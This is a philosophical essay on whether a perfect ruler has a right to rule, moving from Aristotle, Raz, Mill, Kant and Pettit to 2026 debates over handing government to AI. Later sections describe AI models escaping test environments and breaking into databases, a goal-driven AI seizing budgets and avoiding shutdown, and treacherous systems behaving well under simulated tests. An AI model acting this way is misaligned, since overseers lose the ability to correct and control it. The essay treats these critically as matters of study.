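The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates the right to rule into several parts. If a ruler sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the ruler may be justified in fining people who drive faster. Drivers may also acquire a duty to keep to the limit simply because the ruler has announced it. On the fullest account, the ruler can permissibly enforce the limit, can create a duty to obey it, and has a right to rule without interference. Permission to use force is often easier to justify than a duty to obey. For example, a stranger may pull you out of the path of a lorry,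 but that doesn't give you a duty to follow the stranger's orders afterwards.

### The case for obedience

Aristotle thinks political office should go to people with the qualities that government needs. If a city has one fine flute, the best player should have it, not the player from the best family, because noble birth doesn't improve anyone's playing. In Book III of the *Politics*, he considers what to do with a godlike citizen for whom it would be absurd to make laws. Greek democracies exiled people who became too powerful, and in legend the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he was so far superior to the rest of the crew. Aristotle sees some justice in exiling people for excessive wealth or popularity, but not for virtue. Making the godlike citizen a subject would be like claiming to rule over Zeus, and it would be wrong to make him take turns at being governed. Aristotle concludes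 that the only remaining option is for everyone to obey him gladly for life.

This citizen must surpass all the others combined, because many ordinary people together may judge better than one wise man, just as a dinner to which many contribute may be better than one provided by a single person. A perfect ruler would meet even this standard. But Aristotle argues by ruling out the alternatives, and he leaves out at least one, which is that the citizens could keep power and ask the perfect ruler for advice. He also admits that if only the good hold office, everyone else is denied that honour.

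Joseph Raz justified authority by what it does for the people who obey it. According to his "normal justification thesis", the usual way to show that a ruler has authority over people is to show that they will probably do better at what they already have reason to do by following the ruler's orders than by deciding for themselves. A baker, for instance, already has reason not to poison her customers. If a food inspector knows more about preservatives than she does, she will do less harm by keeping to his limits than by guessing.

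Raz adds that an order should replace the baker's own reasons for and against the action instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the inspector is right 95% of the time and the baker 70%. If she obeys only when she agrees with him, she will do what she would have done without him and be right 70% of the time. She benefits from his knowledge only if she also obeys when she thinks he is wrong.

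Human governments pass Raz's test on some subjects and for some people. A leading pharmacologist may know more about a drug than the ministry that regulates it, and the ministry may then have no authority over her on that subject. A perfect ruler would know more than any pharmacologist, but that would not by itself give it authority over everyone about everything, because Raz also requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people think, for example, that they should choose whom to marry even if someone else would choose better. His theory therefore supports a perfect ruler only if getting the right answer in politics matters more than deciding for ourselves.

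In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma rejects Raz's thesis as a test of legitimacy and compares obeying an authority with taking advice. Someone who ignores excellent financial advice may be foolish, but the adviser has no right to her obedience. Defenders of authority can reply that advice fails when each person gains by ignoring it. If a ruler only advises fishing boats to catch less, each crew has a reason to let the others cut back, and the fish may run out. Some public body therefore needs the power to give orders, though this doesn't show that the wisest body should have it.

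Instrumentalists think we should judge governments entirely by their results. Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a share of power over other people's lives, and that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to the best results. If a perfect ruler would govern better than any electorate, then on this view the ruler, not the electorate, has the right to govern.

Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to a jury. It would be wrong to enforce the verdict of jurors who slept through the trial or convicted the defendant out of prejudice. Brennan thinks that citizens likewise have a right not to be subject to an incompetent electorate. This argument supports a perfect ruler less than Arneson's does, because dismissing a bad jury doesn't give the cleverest person in the courtroom the right to decide the case. Brennan says he need not claim that experts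 are entitled to be bosses, only that incompetent people are not. A perfect ruler could use his argument to justify removing bad governments, but would need another argument to justify taking their place, especially if some human governments were competent enough.

The philosopher A. John Simmons gives an example that is difficult for instrumentalists, who base the right to rule on results. One state takes over part of another against its people's will and then governs them justly. Many people feel that the new government has no right to be there. Instrumentalists can reply that real conquerors nearly always bring injustice and violence, which would explain the feeling. But unless the takeover was itself unjust, a perfect ruler would bring no injustice, so an instrumentalist would have to accept the ruler and treat people's discomfort as a habit learned from worse conquerors.

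Anna Stilz thinks the discomfort has a better basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, large parts of their lives can seem hostile and beyond their grasp. She doesn't require everyone's consent, and she allows a state to override people who reject the basic requirements of justice. But a population that accepted those requirements and wanted to govern itself could object to a perfect ruler.

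### Mill's good despot

People in the nineteenth century often said that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, called this a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since a king has only 24 hours a day to supervise every official in every district. But he was willing to assume such a despot for the sake of argument, because he thought the worst effects of such rule would be on the people.

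Mill believed that few people will think hard about a question if their conclusions can have no practical effect. Under a despot they might learn about politics, but only as someone who has never held a tool might learn about carpentry. He thought their sympathies would shrink too, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it, and that they would end up absorbed in their private comforts. In an advanced country, he considered a good despot more harmful than a bad one, because a good one weakens people's thoughts, feelings and energies more. He blamed the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans too feeble to rebel against Tiberius.

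Mill's evidence for these causal claims is thin. He relies on a few sweeping statements about history, including a contemptuous one about "Oriental" peoples. Self-government doesn't always make people active, since voters in a large democracy have almost no chance of changing the result and may reasonably spend their time on other things. Mill's mechanism is still plausible. Most people know more about running their own household than about their country's pension system, and they have much more control over the household.

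Even if Mill is right that passivity is bad for people, a perfect ruler would remedy it, for example by letting towns run their own schools and encouraging newspapers to criticise the ruler. Mill foresaw this reply and argued that a despot who allowed this would sooner or later face a public that disagreed with him. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he did not, he would have to suppress the opposition or enter a conflict he would lose. Educating the people would lead to the same conflict, because people who learn to think want to control their own affairs. Mill's example is the eighteenth-century French philosophers, who acquired their desire for freedom at Jesuit schools.

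The conflict might be milder under a perfect ruler. If people knew the ruler was always right, they might argue freely and then defer to it, as a chess club might argue about a move and then accept a grandmaster's verdict. But they might not keep arguing for long if they knew the correct answer would arrive anyway. A ruler who wanted them to keep thinking might have to let them settle some questions themselves and get some of them wrong.

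### Kant and the kind father

Kant also objected to benevolent rule, but he was less concerned than Mill with how it affects people's characters. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he imagined a ruler who treats subjects as a father treats young children who can't tell what is good for them. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". However much the subjects receive, they have no right to any of it. They depend on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness to be happy at all.

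Kant gives two reasons why happiness should not be the basis of law. People disagree about what it consists of, so it can't provide a principle that everyone shares. And each person is entitled to pursue happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom. Perfect knowledge might help with the disagreement, because the ruler could work out what would make each subject happy and treat each one accordingly. But if people are entitled to find their own way to happiness, a ruler who arranges it for them violates that right, even if they end up happy.

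An ideal ruler could avoid being a father in this sense by enforcing equal freedom and leaving people's happiness to them. Kant's other requirements are less clear. In the same essay he says that nobody may coerce the head of state, and that subjects must obey even a law that will probably make them less happy. He also tells legislators to test a law by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, which they could do without holding a vote. A war tax that falls proportionately on everybody passes, even if the people think the war unnecessary, but a levy on some landowners that exempts others of the same class fails. A perfect ruler would always apply this test correctly.

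But Kant also says that one person's will can't decide anything for another without injustice, so only the united will of the people can be the source of law. A perfect ruler who guessed what the people would agree to would be acting on their behalf, and on Kant's principles this ruler's government would be at best a substitute for the people governing themselves.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit's objection applies even to a ruler who does nothing wrong. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, then a slave whose master never gives an order is free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, since the slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him. He says much the same of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her but has the legal power to stop her doing almost anything. Pettit concludes that to be free is to be protected from other people's uncontrolled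 power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Mill had made a similar point about a despot who lets his people govern themselves. They could never forget that he might take their freedom back, and would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

Having a kind master is still bad for a slave, partly because the master might lose his temper, fall into debt, or die and leave the slave to a crueller heir. A perfect ruler poses none of these risks while it remains perfect. Al-Tusi's infallible imam could sin but never does, so Pettit could still say that believers depend on the imam's will. If a ruler were by nature unable to act badly, it would be harder to say what bad treatment its subjects were exposed to.

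Pettit can answer that the subjects still don't control the ruler. In one of his examples, you ask a friend to keep the key to your drinks cupboard and to return it only at a day's notice. When you demand a drink and she refuses, she is interfering with you, but on your terms, and you can end the arrangement tomorrow. If she had taken the key without asking, she would be your master in this small matter, even if she gave it back on the same occasions. She would not have your permission, and no improvement in her judgement would provide it.

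An instrumentalist will ask what people lose by lacking control over a ruler if they receive everything they could have used that control to get. Pettit answers that they lose the standing of a free person, who can look others in the eye without having to please them. It is hard to settle by argument whether this loss matters to someone under a perfect ruler. Nora's position is humiliating partly because her husband is no wiser than she is. Many religious people believe they live under a being with complete power over them and don't feel humiliated.

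Instrumentalists can also point out that an outvoted citizen doesn't control her government either. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that majorities often vote to boss people about, for instance by imposing tariffs on what consumers buy. If it is arrogant to rule others because you know better, he asks, isn't it more arrogant to rule them when you don't? Pettit would reply that the outvoted citizen has an equal share in controlling the government, while a perfect ruler's subjects have none. The difference is real, but one vote among 50 million is a very small share.

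### Acceptable to whom?

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund replied to Caplan that some bosses are legitimate, but that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss. In a later Cato Unbound post (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is still a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) argues that besides knowledge, a ruler needs a justification for ruling that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, but excludes those that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others. A view can be qualified and still be false. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, Estlund says, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because the atheists' objection would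 still count even though they were mistaken.

He thinks democracy can meet this standard without being the most accurate way to make decisions. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the guilty. A coin toss would be just as fair to both sides, but its result would not bind anyone. Likewise, a citizen may have to pay an unjust tax if it came from a democratic procedure that tends to make good decisions and that qualified people can accept.

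Estlund's objection depends on what people can reasonably doubt, not on how well a ruler governs. If only a crazy or vicious person could reject the evidence that a ruler was perfect, Estlund's standard would no longer exclude that ruler. The evidence would have to cover values as well as facts. A libertarian and a socialist might agree that a ruler never made a wrong prediction, and each could still reasonably deny that its policies were the best ones. So the objection would probably apply to any perfect ruler a real society might encounter, but not to every imaginable one.

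Critics have asked why a mistaken opinion should be able to block a justification. Caplan said in Cato Unbound that Estlund's standard came close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* that people who care about the truth should also care about the truth about justification, and it may be true that rulers need a justification that some mistaken people could accept. This reply shows that his position is consistent, but an instrumentalist who doesn't share his intuition about the atheists has little reason to adopt it.

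In another reply, *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* accepts the standard but argues that while qualified people could reject a proposal to give experts more power, they could not reject one to give ignorant people less. This might justify testing voters on basic facts, but it can't justify a perfect ruler, who has the final say over everyone, including those who would pass the test.

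### Does a perfect God have authority?

Theologians and philosophers of religion have discussed the extreme case, a ruler who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Many people, religious or not, assume that if such a God exists, humans have a duty to obey. Murphy (2018), in *An Essay on Divine Authority*, argues that none of the usual arguments establishes this. God's perfection may give people excellent reasons to do what God says, and even to accept God's authority. But in Murphy's view, they have no duty to do something just because God commands it unless they have already accepted that authority.

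Nicholas Hadsell tried to fill the gap by arguing that God is our parent, and that parents need authority to carry out their duties to the children they bring into existence. Swan, in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, replies that this authority fades as children grow up. Parents can warn an adult daughter about a disastrous marriage and plead with her to reconsider, but they can no longer order her to be home by nine. Adults know far less than God, but Swan thinks what matters is that they can still weigh reasons and decide for themselves.

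Swan thinks God gains authority over adults through a covenant, a solemn agreement that creates duties. In Exodus, Moses puts God's terms to the Israelites at Mount Sinai, and they answer that they will do everything God has said. Later generations renew the agreement and hear all of it read aloud every seventh year. The dietary laws bind the Israelites but not the neighbouring peoples, who never agreed to them. Some biblical commands, such as the one against killing that God gives Noah, seem to apply to everyone without any agreement. His explanation is that people already had reason to treat killing as forbidden.

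John Hare disagrees with Murphy. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2* summarises his view that people are accountable to God whether or not they acknowledge it, and that God's choices can create new reasons for action. Hare's argument relies on a particular relationship between God and human beings, so a perfect ruler that was not God would have to show that it had a comparable relationship with its subjects. If Murphy and Swan are right, perfection would not be enough even for God, and a lesser ruler would need its subjects' agreement too.

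### Why a perfect ruler might step down

These objections create a problem for the idea of a perfect ruler as well as for its right to rule. If governing themselves is part of what is good for people, a ruler who looks for the best way to govern has to include it. The argument has four steps:

1. A perfect ruler always carries out the best way to govern.
2. Under the best way to govern, the people have the final say.
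3. A ruler is whoever has the final say.
4. So whoever carries out the best way to govern stops being the ruler.

A perfect ruler could then exist only until it acted on what it knew. The argument depends on its second premise, which someone may reject by denying that self-government has any value of its own. Raz's marriage example suggests why self-government might have such value. Parents who choose a good husband for their daughter can't give her a husband she chose for herself. Similarly, a ruler can't give people laws they made themselves, even if the laws are the ones they would have made. *Estlund on Epistocracy* similarly suggests that the feasible options may depend on who decides. A ruler can't achieve an outcome that includes self-government by ruling.

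Self-government may be valuable in itself, but not valuable enough to outweigh a perfect ruler's better decisions. Suppose the ruler's decisions are worth 10 a year to a country, and the people's own decisions would be worth 6. The ruler should step down only if self-government is worth more than 4 a year in itself. If the people governed with the ruler as their adviser, their decisions might be worth 9, and self-government would only have to be worth more than 1. Democracy with the ruler's advice is therefore a much stronger alternative to perfect rule than democracy without it. But in a country on the brink of nuclear war, the people's decisions might be worth so little that the ruler ought to stay.

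In these numbers, self-government is one benefit among others. An instrumentalist like Arneson could treat it the same way if he counted it as a result. Pettit and Estlund treat it as closer to a right. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would do more good. If self-government is like this, the ruler may have to step down even when keeping it in power would produce more total benefit.

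A ruler can also step down gradually. Taylor (2006), in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, argues that Kant supported enlightened monarchs only because their rule would bring about its own end. The monarch keeps order and permits free discussion, the people learn to think for themselves, and the monarch gradually gives up power to their representatives. Kant expected monarchs to do this out of a need for money rather than out of goodness. They would have wars to fund, and an educated population with some say over taxes would provide the money. A perfect ruler would bring about the same transition deliberately.

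Mill likewise accepted temporary dictators who, like Solon in Athens, used all their power to remove obstacles to freedom. He also thought that some peoples needed a despot, possibly a foreign one, before they could govern themselves. A perfect ruler would know when they were ready. In practice this exception is dangerous, because any dictator can say that the people are not ready yet, and an imperfect ruler who claimed to be perfect could postpone self-government indefinitely.

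The ruler might leave the people to govern themselves and intervene only to prevent a catastrophe. This would preserve most of the activity that Mill valued. But the ruler would decide what counted as a catastrophe, so it would still have the final say, and Pettit would still call it a master. The people could avoid this by writing the list of catastrophes themselves and keeping the power to change it, but the ruler would then be more of an emergency service than a ruler.

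People might also freely choose to be ruled. If they could dismiss the ruler at the next election, they would keep the final say, and the ruler would in effect be an unusually good prime minister. A permanent choice would bind people not yet born, whereas the Israelites in Swan's account renewed their covenant in each generation. Kant thought nobody could validly sign away all their rights, because someone without rights can't be party to a contract.

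A people who did whatever a perfect adviser told them would be as passive as Mill's subjects, even though they held all the power and had nobody to fear. To prevent this, the adviser might have to withhold some answers, as a teacher does when she wants her pupils to learn algebra. But it would then have considerable power, because it would be secretly deciding which mistakes to let the country make.

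If value pluralism is true, there may also be no fact about how much good government is worth giving up for self-government. Ruling and stepping down could then both be maximal (no option is better) without either being optimal (at least as good as every other option). The ruler could ask the people which they prefer, but if it treated their answer as binding, it would already have given them the final say.

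## Would an AI ruler escape the objections to human ones?

Like Plato and Kant, supporters of AI rule start from human corruption. When people overthrow corrupt rulers, the new rulers turn out to be just as corrupt because they are human too. Supporters conclude that a nonhuman mind should rule instead. It would study fairness, good government and human values more thoroughly than any person could. Each version would design the next, and after enough generations the AI would be free of its original builders' faults.

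Some supporters add that an AI should take power soon, before greedy people teach AI systems to be greedy. That weakens their case, because they concede that an AI's character depends on who trains it. Somebody would have to be good enough to train it well, and their argument starts from the premise that nobody is. Self-improvement might not correct a flaw in the AI's original character either. If a clockmaker sets each new clock by the last one, and the first is five minutes fast, all the others will be too, even if her workmanship keeps improving.

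By the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry were debating a more careful proposal called "handover", in which humans deliberately give AI systems the final say in government for the sake of human interests. Supporters think that AI systems might serve those interests better than people do. The blogger Scott Alexander defended handover that October and complained that some critics confused it with "successionism", the view that AI systems should replace humanity even at the expense of human interests. He rejects successionism, but a few people do support it. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who believes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are an intermediate step.

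### What handover would involve

Alexander starts from the liberal idea that the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals, by providing services such as public order and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, towns would eventually let them do it, and he sees no reason to make an exception for legislators or presidents.

A town that automates its rubbish collection still has a council that can cancel the contract. If the town automated the council too, residents who disliked the service might have nobody to complain to except the system that provided it.

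Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest. The weakest concerns armies. An elected president who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers to obey and workers to keep the economy going, and many would refuse. AI could replace both groups. Somebody would then have to command the AI soldiers, and dividing the command would not remove the danger. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve every order, they could still agree to seize power together. Alexander therefore suggests building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group.

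He calls this "Kemalist AI", a name that recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The history behind the name is worrying. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's principles, and in 1960 officers overthrew an elected government. The new regime later hanged the deposed prime minister. Soldiers who are loyal to democracy must decide when a government has stopped being democratic, and there may be nobody who can overrule them.

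In a stronger version, Alexander asks readers to imagine a presidential election between four well-known American politicians and a future version of Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic. This Claude can't lie, has no wants of its own, consults wiser people when a problem is beyond its ability, and agrees with the reader about policy more than any of its rivals do. Alexander answers Kant's remark about crooked wood by saying that some machines cut right angles to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

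Another version gives each citizen an AI representative. A citizen might train hers by writing essays or filling in a questionnaire, and it would vote as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. She could overrule it at any time. This would help with a weakness of direct democracy: voters have little time to read complicated proposals, and interest groups can hide things in them. But the representatives would still disagree when their citizens did, so they would need a rule for combining their votes.

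In the strongest version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned with human interests, and let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo quotes Alexander's instruction to such an AI as "please arrange the world as you see fit". This requires more trust than Yudkowsky's proposal, since his AI would first have to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

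These versions differ in who has the final say. If voters can dismiss an AI president at the next election, or overrule their AI representatives on any issue, they are still in charge. The godlike AI would be a ruler in the full sense. Someone could therefore vote for the AI president and reject the godlike AI without contradiction, just as people can hire a good lawyer without signing over everything they own.

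### What Alexander assumes

Alexander's case depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. His presidential candidate is perfectly aligned because he stipulates that it is. He thinks readers who keep looking for its hidden flaw are avoiding the question, and he is entitled to ask what they would object to if there were no flaw. But an answer about a flawless candidate gives little guidance to voters who face a real one. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent, and Rost's work on how people judge rulers much wiser than themselves suggests that the usual tests would fail when people needed them most.

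Alexander also needs more from alignment than some researchers are trying to provide. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith does not require an AI that people would happily give arbitrary power, and considers that goal unclear and unnecessarily ambitious. Similarly, a bank can find a cashier who never steals and still have no one it should hand the bank over to. Solving Carlsmith's more modest problem could give people very useful AI systems but no candidate for the ruler in Alexander's strongest version.

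Some researchers expect people to defer to AI systems that are far from godlike. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a strategy in which AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood thinks this would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. One condition is that the systems are not scheming against the people who rely on them. Such systems would probably be easier to check than a godlike one. But because they would build their own successors, a mistake at this stage could affect everything that came later.

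Talk of gods may also mislead people about what they would be handing power to. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that debating whether machine gods will be good or evil throws away crucial information. In government, people who picture a single mind with unlimited power and kindness may see no reason to ask who owns the data centres, which court would hear a complaint, or what would happen if two AI systems disagreed. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson prefers to compare AI to a library, in a note on the same blog as her *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026). She thinks an AI that could act on its own as a legal person would be more like a city or a corporation. People have long experience of governing corporations, and they have rarely relied on a corporation's kindness instead of supervising it.

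### Consent, purpose and standing

Even if alignment succeeds and the AI governs well, Teslo can't see what democracy would mean under its rule, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. In San Francisco, she met an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He didn't want this, but the only other outcome he could see was that everybody might die, which he feared more.

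Consent is a serious problem for the strongest version of handover, in which a godlike AI arranges the whole world. An American election could at most settle who governs Americans, but this AI would also govern Nigerians and Indonesians, who would have had no vote. Alexander's presidential version does better because it requires a constitutional amendment and then an election.

Teslo also worries that people would have no satisfying way to remain useful to one another. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes feeling uneasy when a friend asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of a Pokémon game. The friend had never run the game before but had a world record after a couple of days of prompting.

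This is an objection to automation more than to AI government. AI could take over people's work while human politicians stayed in office, and an AI ruler could in principle keep some kinds of work for people. An activity also needn't become pointless when machines can do it. Millions of people still play chess, though computers have been better at it since the 1990s. But people play chess for its own sake, while nurses and plumbers value their work partly because somebody needs it, and they would lose that value even if they kept working as a hobby. Government is like nursing in this respect, because citizens could still debate policy for fun but would know that the result made no difference.

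Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects that a person's standing has never depended on how clever they are. A citizen doesn't lose her rights because her neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a machine with better judgement should change that. He adds that humans discovered morality and law, built civilisation and have to live with the consequences of their decisions. He allows that AI systems, trained on nearly all of that civilisation's written record, are in some sense its heirs, but he still thinks it belongs to people.

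The point about standing is the stronger of the two. Like Estlund's objection to bosses who know best, it applies however intelligent the machine becomes. The appeal to inheritance is weaker because no living person discovered law or built Rome, and someone who inherits a house may still hire a manager to run it. Neither argument shows that it would be wrong for people to choose an AI to govern them. A citizen's standing includes the right to vote for whomever she thinks best. She keeps that standing when she votes for somebody cleverer than herself, but she would lose it if the vote were permanent or if somebody else made the choice for her.

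### "Word for word"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes handing government over to AI. In a post of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit reproduced in full, he wrote that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that it does, and he thinks that even if it did, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He concludes that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI."

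An AI ruler would not escape objections about legitimacy. A society that couldn't dismiss its ruler would lack self-determination whether the ruler was a king or a computer, and Pettit's kind master would still be a master if it were an AI. But much of the traditional case against autocracy concerns what power does to human beings. Plato's example of the Persian princes, whom nobody ever contradicted, does not apply literally to a machine that was not raised at court, though some other danger may take its place.

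Amodei distinguishes governing the world from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. The distinction is clear at the extremes but blurry in the middle. An AI system that decides which disability claims to pay automates a clerk's task, but it also exercises some of the state's power over people who need the money. A government could automate thousands of such tasks without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

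Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He was responding to a report by the news site Axios. According to NDTV Profit, Axios cited sources who said that executives at top AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

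His denial does not contradict everything in the report. He was giving his own opinion, and many of his employees could disagree. Ceding some decisions is also much less extreme than surrendering free will. But people at rival companies have a commercial reason to make Anthropic look sinister, and Amodei accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

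Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writings and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Critics often mention a 2023 internal slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase appeared in brackets within a question about the company's vision of a better world and may have been a joke, a proposal or something in between, so it is weak evidence of what the company intended three years later. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. Teslo was a newcomer to that community, and the estimate is a guess about a group with no clear boundaries.

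Leaders of other companies have publicly rejected a handover to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wants people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept handing society over to AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected on religious grounds, saying that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth. Elon Musk has predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, though NDTV Profit interprets this as a warning. In these statements, Altman and Wang don't explain how they would avoid a handover while building more capable systems every few months.

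### Do the opponents have a plan?

In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people who deny that the plan is to hand control to AI still need another plan. He doesn't like handover, but he thinks the alternatives people suggest either involve something worse or would soon fall apart. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all.

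He expects the alternatives to fail because people face strong pressure to let AI systems decide. Ball, who hates the outcome, describes how this could happen in business. Suppose a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories better than people can. If managers who intervene only slow the company down, its owners have a good reason to tell them to stop, and competitors that keep human managers lose customers. After enough of these decisions, people have little control over the economy, even though no machine rebelled and no owner wanted humanity to lose power. Ball calls the belief that something like this is inevitable the "silent consensus". Redwood Research similarly expects that refusing to defer to AI systems will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible.

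Governments sometimes stop this kind of competition. Factories that employed children could undercut their rivals until laws against child labour removed the advantage. A law could likewise require human approval for certain decisions. It would have to prevent people from approving whatever the machine proposed without reading it, and countries that passed such a law might fall behind countries that didn't. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor and restrain the others. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

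Mowshowitz is right that opponents of handover should explain how humans would stay in charge. But handover could be unstable even if all the alternatives are too. Alexander points out that defenders of freedom would have to defeat every would-be dictator, while a dictator would only have to win once. Similarly, an AI ruler's good values would have to survive every upgrade, sabotage attempt and change in circumstances, and a single failure could be permanent. If people can't keep a few generals honest for a thousand years, they may not be able to build a machine that stays honest for that long either.

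Even if handing power to an AI were inevitable, that would not make it legitimate. If a flood is certain to cover a village, the villagers should plan for it, and they may reasonably ask who opened the dam. Mowshowitz's exception matters here too, because a society that can still decide not to build a superintelligent AI has an alternative, though getting every country to agree would be difficult.

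### Would power corrupt a machine?

Human rulers are accused of corruption, ignorance and partiality. An AI might avoid the most familiar form of corruption, since it has no children to inherit its power and no apparent use for a palace or a fortune like Mobutu's.

But a ruler can abuse power without being greedy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A machine whose only goal was to cure malaria would do so faster if it controlled the health budget, and faster still if it controlled all budgets. It could not finish if somebody switched it off. Unless its values counted against taking that control, it would have a reason to do so. Plato worried about rulers whose desires grow once they have power, but a machine could take power that nobody had given it even if its goal never changed.

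There is some evidence that AI systems exceed their authority in this way. According to a column in Gazeta.Ru, OpenAI and Anthropic reported several incidents in one month of 2026 in which their newest models escaped from test environments and broke into other people's websites and databases without being told to. The incidents show that a system with no interest in money can still ignore the limits on what it may do, but they don't show how a future AI would rule, because these systems were being tested.

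AI systems have one advantage over human candidates, which is that engineers can test them as absolute rulers before giving them real power. Nobody can find out how a senator would behave as an absolute ruler without making her one. Engineers can put a copy of an AI system in charge of a simulated government, give it a thousand chances to betray its subjects, and delete the copy afterwards. The test fails if the system can tell that the government is simulated, because a treacherous system would then behave well until its power was real. The test is also limited to temptations that somebody thought to include.

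The same columnist tried a very crude version of this test. He asked three chatbots to play the president of an invented country in a crisis modelled on the eve of the American war with Iran. Each had to stay in office while making an opponent give up nuclear weapons, and he told them to be as pragmatic as possible. One reluctantly agreed to limited strikes and made peace as soon as it could. Another started a war on its first turn, then made large concessions to end it and locked up its critics. The third kept choosing the harshest option until the columnist overthrew it to prevent a nuclear war. One game each is almost no evidence about what any particular system would do, and he did not use the most advanced models. Still, three systems with the same instructions governed in three different ways, so "an AI ruler" is no more specific a description than "a human ruler".

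### Ignorance and partiality

AI should help most with ignorance. It can read every report that reaches a ministry, and it may notice a link between a fertiliser shortage and next year's bread riots that no official would have seen. That is a reason to consult it, but people can take its advice without giving up the final say. In *AI #191*, an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Mowshowitz thinks AI juries might well be more accurate than human ones, but that juries exist to protect the innocent and provide a check on the legal system rather than to be accurate. He would prefer a human jury that could question an AI and had to overrule it deliberately.

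Consulting AI has its own dangers. Bryson points out that a chatbot may cite a source that did not produce its answer, so somebody has to look the source up. On difficult questions, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. When an interviewer asked how to tell whether a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusions, she said there is no simple way. The more powerful the person, the more important it is that a network of other people and institutions can hold that person to account.

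An AI might also be less partial than a person. It has no home town to favour, whereas some national leaders have sent public money to their birth regions. But Aristotle thought that people judge badly in their own case, and an AI ruler that cared about anything at all would have a stake in some of its decisions, such as whether to build its successor, let citizens switch it off, or give votes to copies of itself.

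An AI ruler's other values would come from its training, and people already disagree about what those should be. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) proposes training powerful AI systems to be more libertarian, so that governments can't use them against their own citizens. A social democrat might want a system that cared more about poverty. The AI could apply either set of values impartially, and many citizens could still consider its rule biased.

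### The regress moves to the developers

Kant's regress, in which every master needs another master, would still apply to the people who make an AI ruler. The AI might need nobody to restrain it if its values were good enough, but fallible people would have to choose its values, train it and confirm that the training had worked. Somebody would have to restrain those people, at least until they had finished.

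Moving the problem back from the ruler to its builders could make it easier. A king faces temptation every day, while the builders of an AI ruler would mostly have to behave well during its design, when rivals and inspectors could watch them. Fallible people have also written some constitutions that were better than they were, and programmers have built chess computers that play better than they do. But those programmers could tell from wins and losses that a program was improving, even when they no longer understood its moves. The builders of a ruler would have no such measure, because the people it would govern disagree about what governments are for.

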